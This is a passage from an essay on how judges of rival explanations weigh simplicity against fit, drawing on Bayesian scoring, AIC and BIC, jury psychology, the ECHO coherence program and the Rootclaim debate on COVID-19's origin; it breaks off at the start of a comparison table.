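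Now suppose that each common disease causes its symptom in only half of the people who have it. Someone with both diseases then has a 1 in 4 chance of showing both symptoms, so the Bayes factor is 1/4 and the odds fall to 0.625. The rare disease is now 1.6 times as probable as the two common diseases together. Because probability puts differences in fit and simplicity on a common scale, the judge can compare them without choosing a weight for either. Okasha thought this kind of scale could escape Arrow's theorem.

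### Virtues as parts of the calculation

Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2020), in *From Probability to Consilience*, argue that many explanatory virtues are pieces of this one calculation. They take logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition, so that an explanation's score becomes a sum. Part of the sum comes from the prior. The rest measures how well the explanation E predicts the facts x₁, x₂ and so on, and it has two components:

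- **Descriptiveness** is how well the explanation predicts each fact taken alone: log P(x₁ given E) + log P(x₂ given E) + …
- **Co-explanation** is how much better it predicts the facts together than it does separately: log of P(all the facts given E) ÷ (P(x₁ given E) × P(x₂ given E) × …)

In the original example, every probability is 1 and the logarithm of 1 is 0, so both components are zero for both explanations and the dispute is entirely about priors. The rare disease gets no credit for co-explanation, even though it seems to tie the two symptoms together. Wojtowicz and DeDeo explain that when an explanation makes a fact certain, we learn nothing new from it about the other facts.

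Co-explanation matters when symptoms come and go. Suppose the rare disease is active half the time, causing both symptoms when it is active and neither when it is not. Each common disease is also active half the time, independently of the other. The upper half of this table gives the scores using logarithms to base 2, so that one point is worth a factor of two:

| Facts and explanation | Descriptiveness | Co-explanation | Total |
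|---|---|---|---|
| *Rash; swelling* | | | |
| Rare disease | −2 | +1 | −1 |
| Two common diseases | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| *Rash; symptoms match* | | | |
| Rare disease | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Two common diseases | −2 | 0 | −2 |

The rare disease's symptoms appear together, which halves the odds against it from 2.5:1 to 1.25:1. Having both common diseases is still slightly more probable.

For the same patient, the lower half of the table lists a rash and the fact that the symptoms match (the patient has both or neither), instead of a rash and a swelling. The rare disease guarantees a match, so its advantage moves from co-explanation to descriptiveness, but the totals don't change. Wojtowicz and DeDeo make the same point with body temperature and blood oxygen. So a debater gains nothing by rewording the evidence if the judge adds up the whole score. But if the judge counts co-explanation twice because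 it seems especially important, the rare disease does better when the evidence is listed as a rash and a swelling.

Wojtowicz and DeDeo consider it a mistake to give the components unequal weights, and they describe the errors that result. Someone who overvalues co-explanation compared with descriptiveness will overgeneralise, forcing exceptions to fit a rule. They think that conspiracy theorists may overvalue co-explanation compared with simplicity. A conspiracy theory often explains odd details that the official account leaves unlikely, and connects them, but it needs an ever more elaborate cover-up to do so. A debater defending such a theory could honestly praise both strengths, so the judge would have to remember to count the loss of simplicity against it.

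### What the prior has to supply

This account captures fit completely, since fit is just the probability of the evidence under each explanation. It also captures much of scope, because each extra fact adds a term to every explanation's score, and an explanation that has nothing to do with the fact can only give it the probability it would have had anyway.

Simplicity and coherence with accepted knowledge both go into the prior, and the formula doesn't determine how much either should raise it. Wojtowicz and DeDeo say that the right measure of simplicity depends on the context, and might be the number of causes or the number of words needed to state the explanation. They also distinguish having few causes from connecting many facts, because a sprawling conspiracy connects many facts but has many causes.

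Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, adapt the Bayesian scheme for research on neural networks and define fruitfulness as the probability an explanation gives to data that were not available when it was devised. A judge can calculate this only once the data arrive, so until then a debater who calls an explanation fruitful is making a forecast.

The doctor could avoid these difficulties by taking the priors from medical records. People have tried the full calculation for disputes without such records, including a public debate on the origin of COVID-19, but they had to estimate many of the numbers.

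Some philosophers think an explanation should get credit for its quality beyond what Bayes' rule gives it. *Assessing inference to the best explanation posteriors* (De Pretis, Glielmo and Landes, 2025) lists eight formulas for how well a hypothesis explains some evidence. For the patient whose symptoms are certain, four of the formulas produce a tie and four favour the two common diseases. None rewards the rare disease for being a single cause, because all eight are calculated from probabilities and don't measure simplicity separately.

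De Pretis and colleagues tested several ways of mixing such scores with Bayes' rule. They tried to recover the settings of a simulated financial market from its prices, and gave every possible setting the same prior because they had no sensible way to choose between them. The mixtures beat plain Bayes' rule most of the time, although the results depended on the circumstances and on how they measured success. This is some reason to think that explanatory scores can help when good priors are missing, but it doesn't establish how much weight a judge should give simplicity.

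### Two penalties for the same curve

Statisticians have formulas for weighing simplicity against fit that don't require records of base rates. Suppose two debaters disagree about which of two curves describes 20 measurements. One curve has 2 parameters (numbers adjusted to fit the data) and the other has 4. The extra parameters let the complex curve pass closer to the points. Its log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability it assigns to the data, is −27.5, compared with −30 for the simple curve.

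The two best-known formulas are the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). Both start from the fit and add a penalty for each of the K parameters, and a lower score is better. With n data points and natural logarithms, they are:

AIC = −2 × log-likelihood + 2K

BIC = −2 × log-likelihood + K × log n

| Curve | Parameters | Log-likelihood | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
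| Simple | 2 | −30 | 64 | **65.99** |
| Complex | 4 | −27.5 | **63** | 66.98 |

The complex curve has the better AIC score, and the simple curve has the better BIC score. The data are about 12 times as probable under the complex curve as under the simple one. To justify two extra parameters, AIC requires a factor of about 7.4, while BIC with 20 data points requires a factor of 20. Each debater can therefore support their side with a standard formula, correctly calculated.

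The penalties differ because the formulas have different aims. AIC estimates how well a fitted curve will predict new data from the same source. A fitted curve looks better than it is because it partly fits random errors. Hirotugu Akaike showed that, for large samples and reasonably good models, this inflates the log-likelihood by about one unit per parameter. In 1994, the philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober used his result to defend the role of simplicity in science. On this view, a judge can prefer simpler curves because they tend to predict better, without assuming that nature is simple.

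BIC approximately compares how probable the models are given the data, assuming they were equally probable beforehand. As the data increase, it settles on the simplest of the models that come closest to the truth. AIC isn't guaranteed to do this, because its penalty stays at 2 per parameter however much data there is. *Consistency of the Bayesian Information Criterion for Model Selection* (2026), which studies a method for finding hidden factors behind measurements, explains that a fixed penalty can't be relied on to outweigh the chance improvements in fit from unnecessary parameters.

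There is a limit to how well one formula can do both jobs. *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* (2009) reports a proof by Yang that, for fitting curves to data, no method can both be certain to find the true model in the long run and improve its predictions at the best possible worst-case rate.

*Multimodel Inference* (Burnham and Anderson, 2004) shows that the disagreement is also about priors. AIC gives approximately the same results as BIC would with a particular set of unequal priors. For these two curves, that means treating the complex one as 2.7 times as probable as the simple one before seeing how well either fits. BIC itself uses equal priors, but Burnham and Anderson warn that such a choice "is never innocent". A judge who picks either formula because it seems objective has therefore chosen a prior without noticing.

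Which formula predicts better depends on how many causes affect the outcome and how large their effects are. Burnham and Anderson compared BIC with AICc, a version of AIC corrected for small samples, on simulated data based on 13 body measurements from 252 men. When only one measurement affected the outcome, the average squared error of AICc's predictions was 2.53 times that of BIC's. With four measurements they were about equal, and when all 13 had effects, tapering from large to tiny, AICc's error was 26% smaller. Burnham and Anderson think that tapering effects are almost universal in real data, so they usually recommend AICc. A judge who accepts their simulation could still ask whether the case in dispute has many small causes or a few large ones.

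They also advise using AICc instead of AIC unless there are more than about 40 data points for each parameter in the largest model. The example has only 5 per parameter. AICc is 64.71 for the simple curve and 65.67 for the complex one, so a judge who wanted good predictions and followed this advice would choose the simple curve after all. But with 200 data points and the same difference in fit, the criteria conflict again, because AICc is lower for the complex curve and BIC is lower for the simple one.

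The margins in the example are also small. If the judge converts the scores into probabilities, the complex curve gets 62% under AIC and the simple curve gets 62% under BIC. When the aim is prediction, the judge can use a weighted average of the two curves' predictions instead of choosing one curve. In Burnham and Anderson's simulation, averaging beat the single best model every time. When a debate has to produce a winner, whoever sets the question can at least say beforehand whether the judge should pick the curve that predicts best or the one most likely to be true.

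### How people judge one disease against two

In *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation* (2007), Lombrozo gave university students a version of the patient's case. They played doctors to an alien with two symptoms, such as sore "minttels" and purple spots. One disease always caused both symptoms, and two other diseases always caused one each. When the students weren't told how common the diseases were, 96% chose the single disease as the most satisfying explanation. That was reasonable, since one disease is more probable than two if all three are equally rare.

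In the next experiment, she told 144 students how many of the planet's 750 aliens had each disease, but left them to work out how many had two. She divided them into eight groups of 18, each with different figures. These are the results for five of the groups:

| Probability of two diseases compared with one | Students choosing one disease |
|---|---|
| 1/15 as probable | 94% |
| 1.1 times as probable | 89% |
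| 1.5 times as probable | 61% |
| 2 times as probable | 67% |
| 10 times as probable | 39% |

The students responded to the figures, but they started with a strong preference for one disease. Lombrozo estimated that, as a group, they behaved like someone who starts by assuming the simpler explanation is about four times as probable as the other (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 6) and then uses the figures correctly. So they were equally likely to choose either explanation only when two diseases were about four times as probable as one. By that estimate, about three in five would wrongly choose one disease for the patient with the rash and the swollen knee, where two diseases are 2.5 times as probable.

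About half of the students said they had chosen the more probable explanation, but some of them had chosen the less probable one. A judge who gives probability as the reason for a verdict may therefore still be relying on simplicity. Most of the students could have done the calculation, since 69% solved a separate problem that required the same multiplication.

The preference could also distort what people remembered. In a third experiment, 108 students watched screens of aliens with and without each disease, chose an explanation, and then estimated how common the diseases were. In the group for whom two diseases were twice as probable as one, about 7% of the aliens they had seen had the single disease. Students who had chosen the two diseases estimated 8% on average, but those who had chosen the single disease estimated 19%. They didn't make similar errors about the other diseases, and Lombrozo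 concluded that the choice had probably altered the estimate, not the reverse. A judge could guard against this by writing down the base rates before choosing a side.

Lombrozo returned to the case in which having both diseases was 1.5 times as probable as having the single disease, and this time told students that about 73 aliens had both, compared with 50 who had the single disease. The share of students choosing the single disease fell from 61% to 17%. Asking for the "most likely" explanation instead of the "most satisfying" one, without giving the extra figure, reduced the share only to 46%.

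Debate can help here because the debater defending the two diseases has a strong incentive to state the missing figure, and the judge can check it with one multiplication. But the judge needs base rates to multiply, and Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022) suggest that people may use simplicity as a cue precisely when they are unsure of the priors and likelihoods. Most disputes in which debaters argue about simplicity involve this uncertainty.

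### Unseen effects and extra causes

People don't always reward scope the way philosophers recommend. Wojtowicz and DeDeo describe a 2011 experiment by Sangeet Khemlani and colleagues, who asked people why a woman called Lois painted her nails in the shower. One explanation was that she was afraid of spilling polish on an antique rug. The other was that she was obsessive-compulsive, which would also predict many habits nobody had mentioned. People tended to prefer the first explanation, which predicts fewer unobserved effects. Psychologists call the preference for such explanations the latent scope bias.

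The story of Lois doesn't by itself show that the preference is a mistake, because fear of a spill may be more common than a compulsive disorder. To remove that difference, suppose two diseases are equally common and both always cause a rash, but only one also raises the level of a substance in the blood. If nobody has tested the patient's blood, the diseases are equally probable, and preferring the one with fewer effects is an error. If a test finds a normal level, the preference is correct. A debater could exploit the bias by listing everything the rival explanation predicts and saying that nobody has observed any of it, so the judge should ask whether anyone has checked.

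People don't always prefer fewer causes, either. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* describes a study of 544 adults who each compared a simple explanation with a complex one. They strongly preferred one cause to two when they had two separate effects to explain, as in the alien diagnosis. They modestly preferred one cause to two causes that jointly produced a single effect, and under a third arrangement they preferred the complex explanation.

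Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019), in *Simplicity and complexity preferences in causal explanation*, offer a reason for such reversals. Simple explanations usually have higher priors, but complex ones often fit the data better. They propose that people therefore use simplicity as a rough sign of a high prior and complexity as a rough sign of good fit. If so, people are right to consider both prior and fit, but they are guessing at each. The guess about fit can go wrong in the patient's case, where two diseases sound like a fuller account of two symptoms but the single disease predicts them just as well. Since each debater can appeal to one of these cues, the judge's verdict could depend on which cue they hear more about.

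*Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root* distinguishes the number of causes in an explanation from the number it leaves unexplained, and later research suggests that people prefer to minimise the unexplained ones. The debater defending the two common diseases could exploit this preference by adding that a weak immune system let the patient catch both. The explanation would then have three causes instead of two, but only one would be unexplained, so it may sound simpler. But only 100 people in the town have both diseases, so no more than 100 can have both diseases and a weak immune system. Unless the debater can show that weak immune systems make the two diseases occur together more often than 1 time in 400, the odds should stay at 2.5 to 1.

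## Jury trials: choosing between two stories of the same evidence

Jurors in a murder trial have to choose between explanations, but for most of what they decide, they have no records like those a doctor can use to look up how common a disease is. The jury trial is one of the oldest institutions in which opponents defend rival explanations of the same evidence before people who know less about the case than they do. Psychologists have studied how jurors decide.

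Trials differ from most AI debates because the two sides have unequal tasks. A prosecutor must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, so the defence can win with the worse explanation, or with none. Jurors also hear most of the evidence from witnesses, in a jumbled order, and must work out for themselves how it fits together.

### How jurors build a story

In the 1980s, the psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie asked mock jurors to explain their verdicts in a case based on a real murder trial. Frank Johnson admitted stabbing Alan Caldwell to death after the two men stepped outside a bar. The prosecution said it was first-degree murder, and the defence said it was self-defence. The witnesses left it unclear whether Caldwell had attacked Johnson with a razor just before the stabbing.

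*Explanation-Based Decision Making* (Pennington and Hastie, 1987) describes a "story model" in which jurors first turn the evidence into a story, a sequence of events connected by causes and people's goals. They then learn the possible verdicts from the trial judge's instructions and pick the one that best matches their story. In interviews, jurors who reached different verdicts had built different stories, but they did not differ in how they understood the verdicts. So if the model is right, most disagreements between jurors come from how they explain the evidence.

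Hastie and Pennington (1996), in *The O.J. Simpson Stories*, list the features that make a juror accept a story and feel sure of it:

- Coverage is how much of the evidence the story accounts for.
- Coherence has three parts. A consistent story doesn't contradict itself or any evidence the juror believes. A plausible story matches what the juror knows about how people usually behave. A complete story has no obvious gaps, such as a planned killing without a motive.
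- Uniqueness is the lack of a coherent rival. A juror who can tell two good stories about the evidence will be less sure of either.

Coverage is close to Kuhn's scope, and consistency and plausibility together make up most of what he meant by consistency. Kuhn's list doesn't include completeness, but it does include simplicity, which is missing here. Jurors can make a story more complete by adding motives and plans that no witness mentioned, but a judge who valued simplicity would count each addition against the story because it is a further assumption.

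Hastie and Pennington applied the model to the 1995 trial of O.J. Simpson, whom the jury acquitted of murdering his former wife and another man. The prosecution told one story, of jealous rage. The defence offered several, including one in which a racist detective planted blood and a glove and another in which careless technicians contaminated the samples. Either story would explain much of the physical evidence without making Simpson the killer.

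The prosecution also presented evidence that Simpson had beaten his wife. Several jurors said afterwards that they saw no link between the beatings and the murder, so this evidence had little effect on their verdicts. Hastie and Pennington conclude that nobody could have predicted the effect of a piece of evidence, even the DNA results, without knowing its role in each juror's story. They call their analysis speculative, and it relies on what jurors said after the trial, when they had a verdict to defend.

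They also think that Black jurors found the planted-evidence story more plausible than white jurors did because Black jurors had experienced and heard about more police misconduct. They don't regard this as an unreasonable bias. Nobody knew how often police commit such misconduct, so nobody could say whose prior was more accurate. On Norton's view, astronomers weighing simplicity in 1600 had the same difficulty.

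### The same evidence in a different order

The interviews could not show that stories cause verdicts, because jurors might choose a verdict first and make up a story to justify it. To test this, Pennington and Hastie played 130 college students a recorded summary of the Johnson case. It had 50 statements for the prosecution, followed by 50 for the defence. The students then chose between murder and not guilty.

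Everyone heard the same 100 statements, but not in the same order. In story order, a side's statements followed the events as they happened. In witness order, they followed the testimony in the original trial, which jumped back and forth in time. Each side's evidence could come in either order, which made four versions. The table gives the percentage of students who chose murder:

| | Defence in story order | Defence in witness order |
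|---|---|---|
| Prosecution in story order | 59% | 78% |
| Prosecution in witness order | 31% | 63% |

Rearranging the statements moved the conviction rate from 31% to 78%. If the four groups were about equal in size, each had only 32 or 33 students, so the difference between 59% and 63% could easily be due to chance, but the 47-point gap is far too large for that. Students also rated a side's case as stronger when they heard it in story order, and their rating of each side also depended on the order of the other side's evidence.

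Mock jurors in a later experiment remembered the evidence equally well in every version. This counts against the idea that the students forgot more of the evidence when they heard it out of sequence.

The result nearly demonstrates registering emphasis. Story order made one side's coherence easier to see, and verdicts shifted toward that side, although the evidence and the two explanations stayed the same. Nobody had told the students that coherence matters more than coverage. A juror who scored the stories by fixed weights would have reached the same verdict in all four versions, so many of these students can't have been doing that. The experiment doesn't show which ones, because each student heard only one version.

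In the table, the conviction rates were nearly equal (59% and 63%) when both sides used the same order, so the organisers of a debate could require both debaters to present their explanations in the same format. This would remove any advantage from the format, but not from a debater's greater skill at telling stories. The experiment also can't show whether using the same format leads to the right verdict, because it had no correct answer to compare the verdicts with.

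One finding fits the story model badly. Students were most confident in their verdict, whichever it was, when both sides used story order. If uniqueness matters, two clear stories should have left them less sure than one. Pennington and Hastie took the result as further evidence that the strength of the rival story matters, but admitted that they hadn't predicted it. This suggests that in a debate, two well-told explanations may make a judge more confident without giving the judge a better reason to be.

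Instructions may help less than hoped. In *Implications of the Story Model for the Trial Judge's Behavior*, Hastie and Pennington describe how jurors interpreted a rule that people who claim self-defence must "exhaust all means to avoid combat". Jurors frequently did so by imagining what the defendant should have done. Many concluded that he should never have been at the scene and so had lost the right to claim self-defence, which is not what the law says. A judge told to weigh simplicity against fit could similarly interpret the instruction to suit the explanation they already have in mind.

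According to the same paper, jurors give too little weight to witnesses' credibility when a story is consistent and plausible. Hastie and Pennington suspect that trial judges are susceptible to well-formed stories too. They watched only four trial judges, who built stories as the jurors did but spent much more time on credibility and on how strongly each piece of evidence supported a conclusion. These trial judges also tended to decide by comparing the case with ones they remembered. Such memories give a judge a kind of track record to draw on, but nobody else can inspect it.

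### Explanatory coherence as a computation

The story model names the criteria but doesn't specify how jurors combine them. The philosopher Paul Thagard wrote a computer program, ECHO, that does combine them. Thagard (1997), in *Probabilistic Networks and Explanatory Coherence*, describes how it works:

1. The user lists the observations and hypotheses, and ECHO creates a node for each.
2. The user enters which hypotheses explain which observations. ECHO puts a positive link, with a weight of 0.04, between a hypothesis and whatever it explains. If an explanation needs several hypotheses together, ECHO also links them to each other but makes all these links weaker, which is how it rewards simplicity.
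3. ECHO puts a negative link, with a weight of −0.06, between propositions that contradict each other. It does the same for hypotheses that explain the same observation separately, since it treats them as competitors.
4. A special evidence node, always set to 1, has a positive link to every observation. All other nodes start at 0.
5. In each cycle, every node loses 5% of its activation and receives input from its neighbours. ECHO repeats this until the numbers stop changing. A node close to 1 counts as accepted, and one close to −1 as rejected.

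A node's net input is the sum of each neighbour's activation multiplied by the weight of the link. If the net input is positive, the rule for each cycle is:

new activation = 0.95 × old activation + net input × (1 − old activation)

If the net input is negative, the last bracket becomes (old activation + 1). The brackets keep every node between −1 and 1.

The clock, the freezer and the alarm from the family's kitchen make a small network. In the first cycle, each observation rises to 0.04. In the second, the power cut rises to 0.0048 because it receives input from all three observations, while each separate fault receives input from only one and rises to 0.0016. As the power cut's value rises, the negative links lower the values of the faults. The network settles with the power cut at 0.70 and each fault at −0.29.

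ECHO therefore gives a definite verdict, and the verdict stays the same however eloquently anyone defends the faults. Scoring seems to require that consistency, but it also requires weights that can be defended. Thagard tested ECHO's main examples with settings between 0.01 and 0.1, and chose 0.04, −0.06 and 0.05 because they tend to make networks settle quickly. That is a sensible programming reason, but it doesn't show that these settings give simplicity or scope the importance it deserves. Thagard also found that ECHO performs well over a range of settings as long as the positive links are weak relative to the negative ones, so the exact numbers may not matter much.

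The user's entries can matter far more. The power cut won in that run because it was entered as explaining the clock's reading, despite the missing hour. ECHO's basic input records that a hypothesis explains an observation, but not how closely. If the user instead enters the power cut as contradicting the clock's reading, the same weights produce the opposite verdict. The power cut falls to −0.56, and the three faults settle between 0.34 and 0.50. The user therefore has to settle the debaters' disagreement about the missing hour before running the program.

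Byrne (1995), in *The Convergence of Explanatory Coherence and the Story Model*, applied ECHO to the Johnson case. Critics had complained that programmers supply the explanations themselves, so Byrne used the stories that two of Pennington and Hastie's mock jurors had told. Both had watched the same testimony. Juror 109 chose not guilty, and Juror 128 chose first-degree murder. Byrne entered the events in each story, the links the juror had drawn between them, the legal definitions of the four possible verdicts and 19 statements from the testimony. These are the results:

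| | Juror 109's story | Juror 128's story |
|---|---|---|
| Not guilty | **0.40** | −0.54 |
| Manslaughter | −0.40 | −0.28 |
| Second-degree murder | −0.09 | 0.49 |
| First-degree murder | 0.03 | **0.57** |
| Total coherence without the testimony | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| Total coherence with the testimony | 0.59 | 0.78 |

When ECHO ran each juror's story, it reached that juror's verdict. The witnesses contradicted each other and the stories led to opposite verdicts, but adding the testimony still made both stories more coherent because the network could reject testimony that didn't fit. It accepted everything the defendant said when it ran Juror 109's story, and rejected nearly all of it when it ran Juror 128's.

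Byrne took the match as support for both theories, but the support is weak. Each network contained only the story the juror had accepted, and a murder verdict from a story of self-defence would have been surprising. Byrne acknowledged that including the stories the jurors had rejected would make a better test. He also suggested bringing two such jurors together to see whether the one with the more coherent story would win the argument. Juror 128 had the more coherent story, but a win for 128 would show only that coherence persuades people, not that it leads them to the truth.

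Thagard, who invented ECHO, later tried to explain the O.J. Simpson verdict. In *Why wasn't O.J. convicted?* (2003), he compared explanations based on ECHO's kind of coherence, Bayesian probability, wishful thinking, and a model that adds jurors' emotions to the network. He judged the model with emotions the most plausible, so he did not think explanatory coherence alone accounted for the verdict.

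### Evidence that moves towards the verdict

Activation in ECHO flows both ways along every link, so observations support a hypothesis, and the hypothesis in turn supports the observations that agree with it. The psychologist Keith Holyoak and the legal scholar Dan Simon found that people reason in much the same way.

Holyoak and Simon (1999) asked people to decide a legal dispute that depended on several separate questions, and varied the information about one of them. Simon and colleagues (2004) report that more people decided in favour of the side that the new information helped. People's answers to all the other questions also moved towards that side, even where those questions had little or nothing to do with the new information. Researchers call this movement a coherence shift.

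Some shifts of this kind are reasonable. If a fingerprint convinces a juror that the defendant is guilty, the juror has good reason to think the defendant's alibi witness was lying, but no such reason to change an answer to an unrelated question.

*The Redux of Cognitive Consistency Theories* reports another series of experiments, which used a legal case with complicated facts. One study varied the strength of the evidence, and another varied the standard of proof. Both changes affected how many people chose each verdict, but people's assessments of the facts still shifted to fit their verdict in the same way. The shifts were also similar among people with different attitudes. When people changed their minds about the verdict, their assessments of the facts changed to match the new one.

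Simon (2004), in *A Third View of the Black Box*, concludes that people come to overestimate the support for whatever they decide. Simon and Read, in *Toward a General Framework of Biased Reasoning*, suggest that this can be useful, because coming to see conflicting clues as agreeing lets people escape the conflict and act. People often face many ambiguous clues that point in different directions and can't be compared on a common scale. A judge who has to trade simplicity against fit faces this kind of conflict.

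These findings are a problem for any judge who scores a trade-off by grading each virtue in turn, because the verdict is supposed to follow from the grades. A judge who already leans towards the power cut may grade it as simple, then as broader in scope than it is, and then decide that an hour on a cheap clock hardly matters. The scorecard will look like a careful argument for the verdict, even though the judge's early leaning produced many of the grades. Boyer-Kassem's median rule would not help much, because it limits the effect of one exaggerated grade, while a coherence shift can move most of the grades together.

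The weight a judge gives each explanatory virtue may also shift during a debate. In experiments on everyday choices, such as which apartment to rent, people changed how important they considered each feature as they came to favour one option. A judge who begins to favour the simpler explanation could therefore sincerely decide, halfway through a debate, that simplicity matters more than they had thought.

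This also explains how a debater's emphasis could affect even a judge who fills in a scorecard. A debater who spends every turn on one virtue, and wins that point, may raise the judge's grades for the others without mentioning them. An organiser could test for this by changing one fact that bears only on simplicity and checking whether the judge's grades for fit also change. If they do, the judge isn't scoring the virtues separately. Having a different person grade each virtue, without seeing the other grades, might prevent the shift, though none of these experiments tried it.

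### Is legal proof a comparison of explanations?

Legal scholars disagree about what proof in court is. On the traditional view, the plaintiff in a civil case must show that each part of the claim has a probability above 0.5. Pardo and Allen (2007) argue instead that legal proof is inference to the best explanation. On their theory, called relative plausibility, jurors in a civil case compare the two sides' explanations as wholes and find for the plaintiff if the plaintiff's is more plausible.

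Their case against the traditional answer relies partly on the conjunction problem. Suppose a plaintiff has to prove that a driver was careless and that the carelessness caused an injury. If each claim has a probability of 0.6 and the two are independent, the plaintiff has proved both, but the probability that both are true is only 0.36. In *Relative Plausibility and its Critics*, Pardo and Allen (2018) consider several attempts to rescue a probabilistic account and argue that each explains legal practice less well than their own account does.

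Schwartz and Sober reply that relative plausibility doesn't avoid the conjunction problem. If plausibility behaves like probability, the plaintiff's whole explanation, at 0.36, would beat a defence explanation at 0.30 but would still probably be false. The remaining 0.34 belongs to explanations that neither side offered, so the comparison is subject to van Fraassen's problem of the bad lot.

Other probabilists mainly object to the claim that the theory replaces theirs. Gelbach (2019), in *It's all relative*, agrees that the theory is an attractive description of fact-finding but considers it consistent with Bayesian methods. Allen and Pardo complain that probabilists have no objective way to measure the strength of evidence. Wittlin replies in *Common problems of plausibility and probabilism* that people who compare plausibility have none either, but she doesn't think this lack seriously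 threatens the accuracy of verdicts.

Simon tends to agree with Allen and Pardo's conclusion but not with how they support it. In *Thin empirics* (2019), he complains that they make a claim about how proof works without offering data or a testable hypothesis, and says that the story model can't fill the gap. In *Clarifying relative plausibility*, Allen and Pardo respond to twenty commentaries and add detail for critics who found the theory ambiguous.

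Günther and Friedrich (2026), in *A Bayesian Justification for the Scenario Approach to Legal Proof*, put the question that matters most for a judge to a related theory, which tells courts to choose the scenario with the best balance of virtues. Suppose two scenarios explain the evidence equally well, but one fits better with what we know about the world and the other is more coherent. Which is best? The theory doesn't specify, so they answer with Bayes' rule. For a scenario made up of several events, they calculate:

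probability given the evidence = degree of explanation × coherence × probability of each event taken separately

The degree of explanation is how many times more probable the scenario makes the evidence. Coherence is how many times more probable the scenario's events are together than they would be if they were independent. Suppose one scenario consists of two independent events with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2. Its coherence is 1, and its prior is 0.06. A rival scenario consists of two events with probabilities of 0.1 each and has a coherence of 5, so its prior is 0.05, slightly lower than the first scenario's. If the rival's coherence were 7, its prior would be 0.07, higher than the first scenario's.

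The formula also prevents a storyteller from making a story more probable by adding convenient details. In one of Günther and Friedrich's examples, Dunnit is supposed to have killed someone in one city, but a witness reported seeing him at the other end of the country at the time. The story becomes much more coherent if he has an identical twin who lives there. But few people have an identical twin in the right city, and the formula multiplies the result by that small probability.

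Allen and Pardo could reply that jurors don't reason like this, and Hastie and Pennington's work suggests that they would be right. Günther and Friedrich answer that they are describing how people ought to judge. They ask why anyone should find against a defendant just because the case against him is more coherent, when his innocence is the more probable explanation. That seems a strong answer for anyone who wants accurate verdicts. But agreeing on the mathematics may not end the dispute. In *Coherence and probability in legal evidence*, Christian Dahlman and Anne Ruth Mackor investigated how coherence relates to probability, and Mackor still did not accept that their findings made the probabilistic approach superior.

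Günther and Friedrich leave open where the priors should come from. They mention starting with a probability of guilt of one half, but describe their account as more of an ideal than a recipe for courts. To use the formula in the Simpson trial, a juror would have needed a figure for how often detectives plant evidence, and the jurors disagreed in large part because their estimates of that differed.

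## The Rootclaim debate on the origin of COVID-19

In a public debate that ended in early 2024, two sides argued over whether the virus that causes COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory or reached people from animals. They had as few records to go on as there were in the Simpson trial, but they put numbers on almost everything. The two judges published their own estimates, so anyone can check which numbers the result depends on.

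### The contest

Saar Wilf is an Israeli entrepreneur who sold a company to PayPal for $169 million. His project Rootclaim answers disputed questions by estimating a Bayes factor for each piece of evidence and multiplying the factors together. Wilf offered to bet $100,000 on any of Rootclaim's conclusions, one of which was that COVID-19 came from a laboratory. Peter Miller, who calls himself a "physics student, programmer, and mountaineer", took the bet, although the stake was a large part of what he owned.

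Alexander (2024), in *Practically-A-Book Review*, gives a long account of what followed. He is a blogger who watched all 15 hours, and he had a small interest in the contest because he was paid $1,000 to hold the stakes. The two sides agreed on two judges: Will van Treuren, a pharmaceutical entrepreneur with a background in bacteriology and immunology, and Eric Stansifer, an applied mathematician with experience in mathematical virology. Each judge received $5,000 for about 100 hours of work. The three sessions covered the early cases, the genetics of the virus and how to combine the evidence. Each session began with long arguments from both sides, followed by three hours for questions. Yuri Deigin, a biotech entrepreneur, stood in for Wilf on genetics.

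### Two explanations, each with a coincidence

Both sides accepted that the outbreak came to light in Wuhan in December 2019, that many of the first known patients had links to the Huanan seafood market, and that the Wuhan Institute of Virology, several miles away, studied bat coronaviruses. They also agreed that the virus has a furin cleavage site, a short stretch of its spike protein that a human enzyme cuts, which helps the virus infect the airways. Its closest known relative, a bat virus called BANAL-52, has no such site because it lacks 12 consecutive letters of genetic code found in the COVID-19 virus.

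Miller argued that the virus passed from bats to another animal, perhaps the raccoon dog, and that traders brought infected animals to the market. This would explain why the first confirmed patients were market vendors, and why positive samples were most common in the corner where most of the wildlife was sold. He had to accept as a coincidence that the outbreak, which could have begun in many places, began in the city with Asia's biggest coronavirus laboratory. Working from population figures, Miller put the chance of this at 3% and Wilf at 1.5%. Miller added that Wuhan's role in the wildlife trade might raise it to 10%.

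Wilf and Deigin argued that the institute had added a furin cleavage site to a bat virus, that a worker caught the virus, and that it spread unnoticed until someone carried it into a crowded market. They pointed to a 2018 grant proposal called DEFUSE, in which the institute and American colleagues planned to add such sites to bat coronaviruses. Their account explains why the outbreak began in Wuhan and why the virus has the site. It leaves the market as a coincidence, because a leak could have surfaced at any of thousands of places in Wuhan, and the virus surfaced at one that sold wild animals.

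It's hard to say which explanation is simpler. A lab leak would explain both the outbreak's location and the insertion in the virus with a single cause, but it also requires a parent virus that the institute never listed, an experiment that nobody has documented and a successful cover-up. The funder had rejected the DEFUSE proposal, which assigned the engineering to the American side. Animal spillover requires no secret work, but nobody has found an infected animal from the market. The authorities killed the animals there without testing any raccoon dogs.

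### The verdict

Both judges decided for Miller. Stansifer wrote 30,000 words on what had persuaded him before adding a Bayesian calculation. He was "not convinced that this Bayesian calculation is even an appropriate way" to compare the two origins, but thought it fair to attempt one after criticising Rootclaim's at such length. Van Treuren reasoned through the question intuitively, did the calculation separately, and was relieved when the two results agreed. He thought Bayesian methods "maximize legibility, not objectivity", and tend to hide the intuitive part of the reasoning in the choice of evidence and values.

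So both judges treated the numbers as a supplement to their reasoning, which limits what anyone can infer from their tables. The tables still show how strong each judge thought each piece of evidence was.

Official assessments remain split in 2026. In January 2025, the CIA judged with low confidence that a research-related origin was more likely. That June, a World Health Organization advisory group reported that most of the available evidence supported spread from animals, but that the group could not rule out a laboratory leak.

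### Two items in six tables

Alexander compared the estimates of both debaters and both judges with his own and those of Daniel Filan, who had also watched the debate. In the shortened version below, "L 20" means that the evidence is 20 times as probable if the virus leaked from a laboratory as if it came from animals, and "A 20" means the reverse. The numbers in each column multiply to give its final odds, apart from rounding.

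| | Wilf | Miller | Stansifer | Van Treuren | Alexander | Filan |
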